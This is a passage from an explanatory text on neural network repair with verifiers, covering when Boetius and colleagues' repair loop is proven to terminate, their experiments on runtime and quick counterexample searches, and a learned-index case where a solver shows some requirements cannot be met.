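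Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for linear models and single neurons if the verifier returns the worst violation each time, the requirement is linear and the region is bounded. In these cases the verifier can always return a worst violation at a corner of the region, and the region has only finitely many corners. They also proved that the loop can run forever if the region is unbounded. In 2023 they left open whether the loop always ends for a full network and a bounded region, because the worst violation can then lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change.

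Their experiments showed no sign of the theoretical danger of endless loops with either verifier. Repairs failed because they ran out of time or because the repair step could not satisfy all the counterexamples on the list. Searching for the worst violation often saved rounds, but each search took longer, so stopping early was usually faster on the larger networks. It often helped to first run a quick search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove there are none. Running one before the verifier was the fastest approach in 70% of the 50 cases involving digits, although the verifier still had to provide the final proof.

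Some requirements are impossible to meet, and a repair loop may not show this. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000, aiming to keep the error within a set limit. Each model has a single input, so checking the two ends of each interval is enough, and a solver can find the best weights directly. With a limit of 100 positions, the solver repaired 72% of the models, while an existing loop-based method, which they capped at two rounds, repaired 58%. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so no choice of weights would have let the other 28% meet the limit with the small safety margin the solver used. A developer using only the loop would not have known whether to run more rounds, relax the limit or choose a different kind of model.
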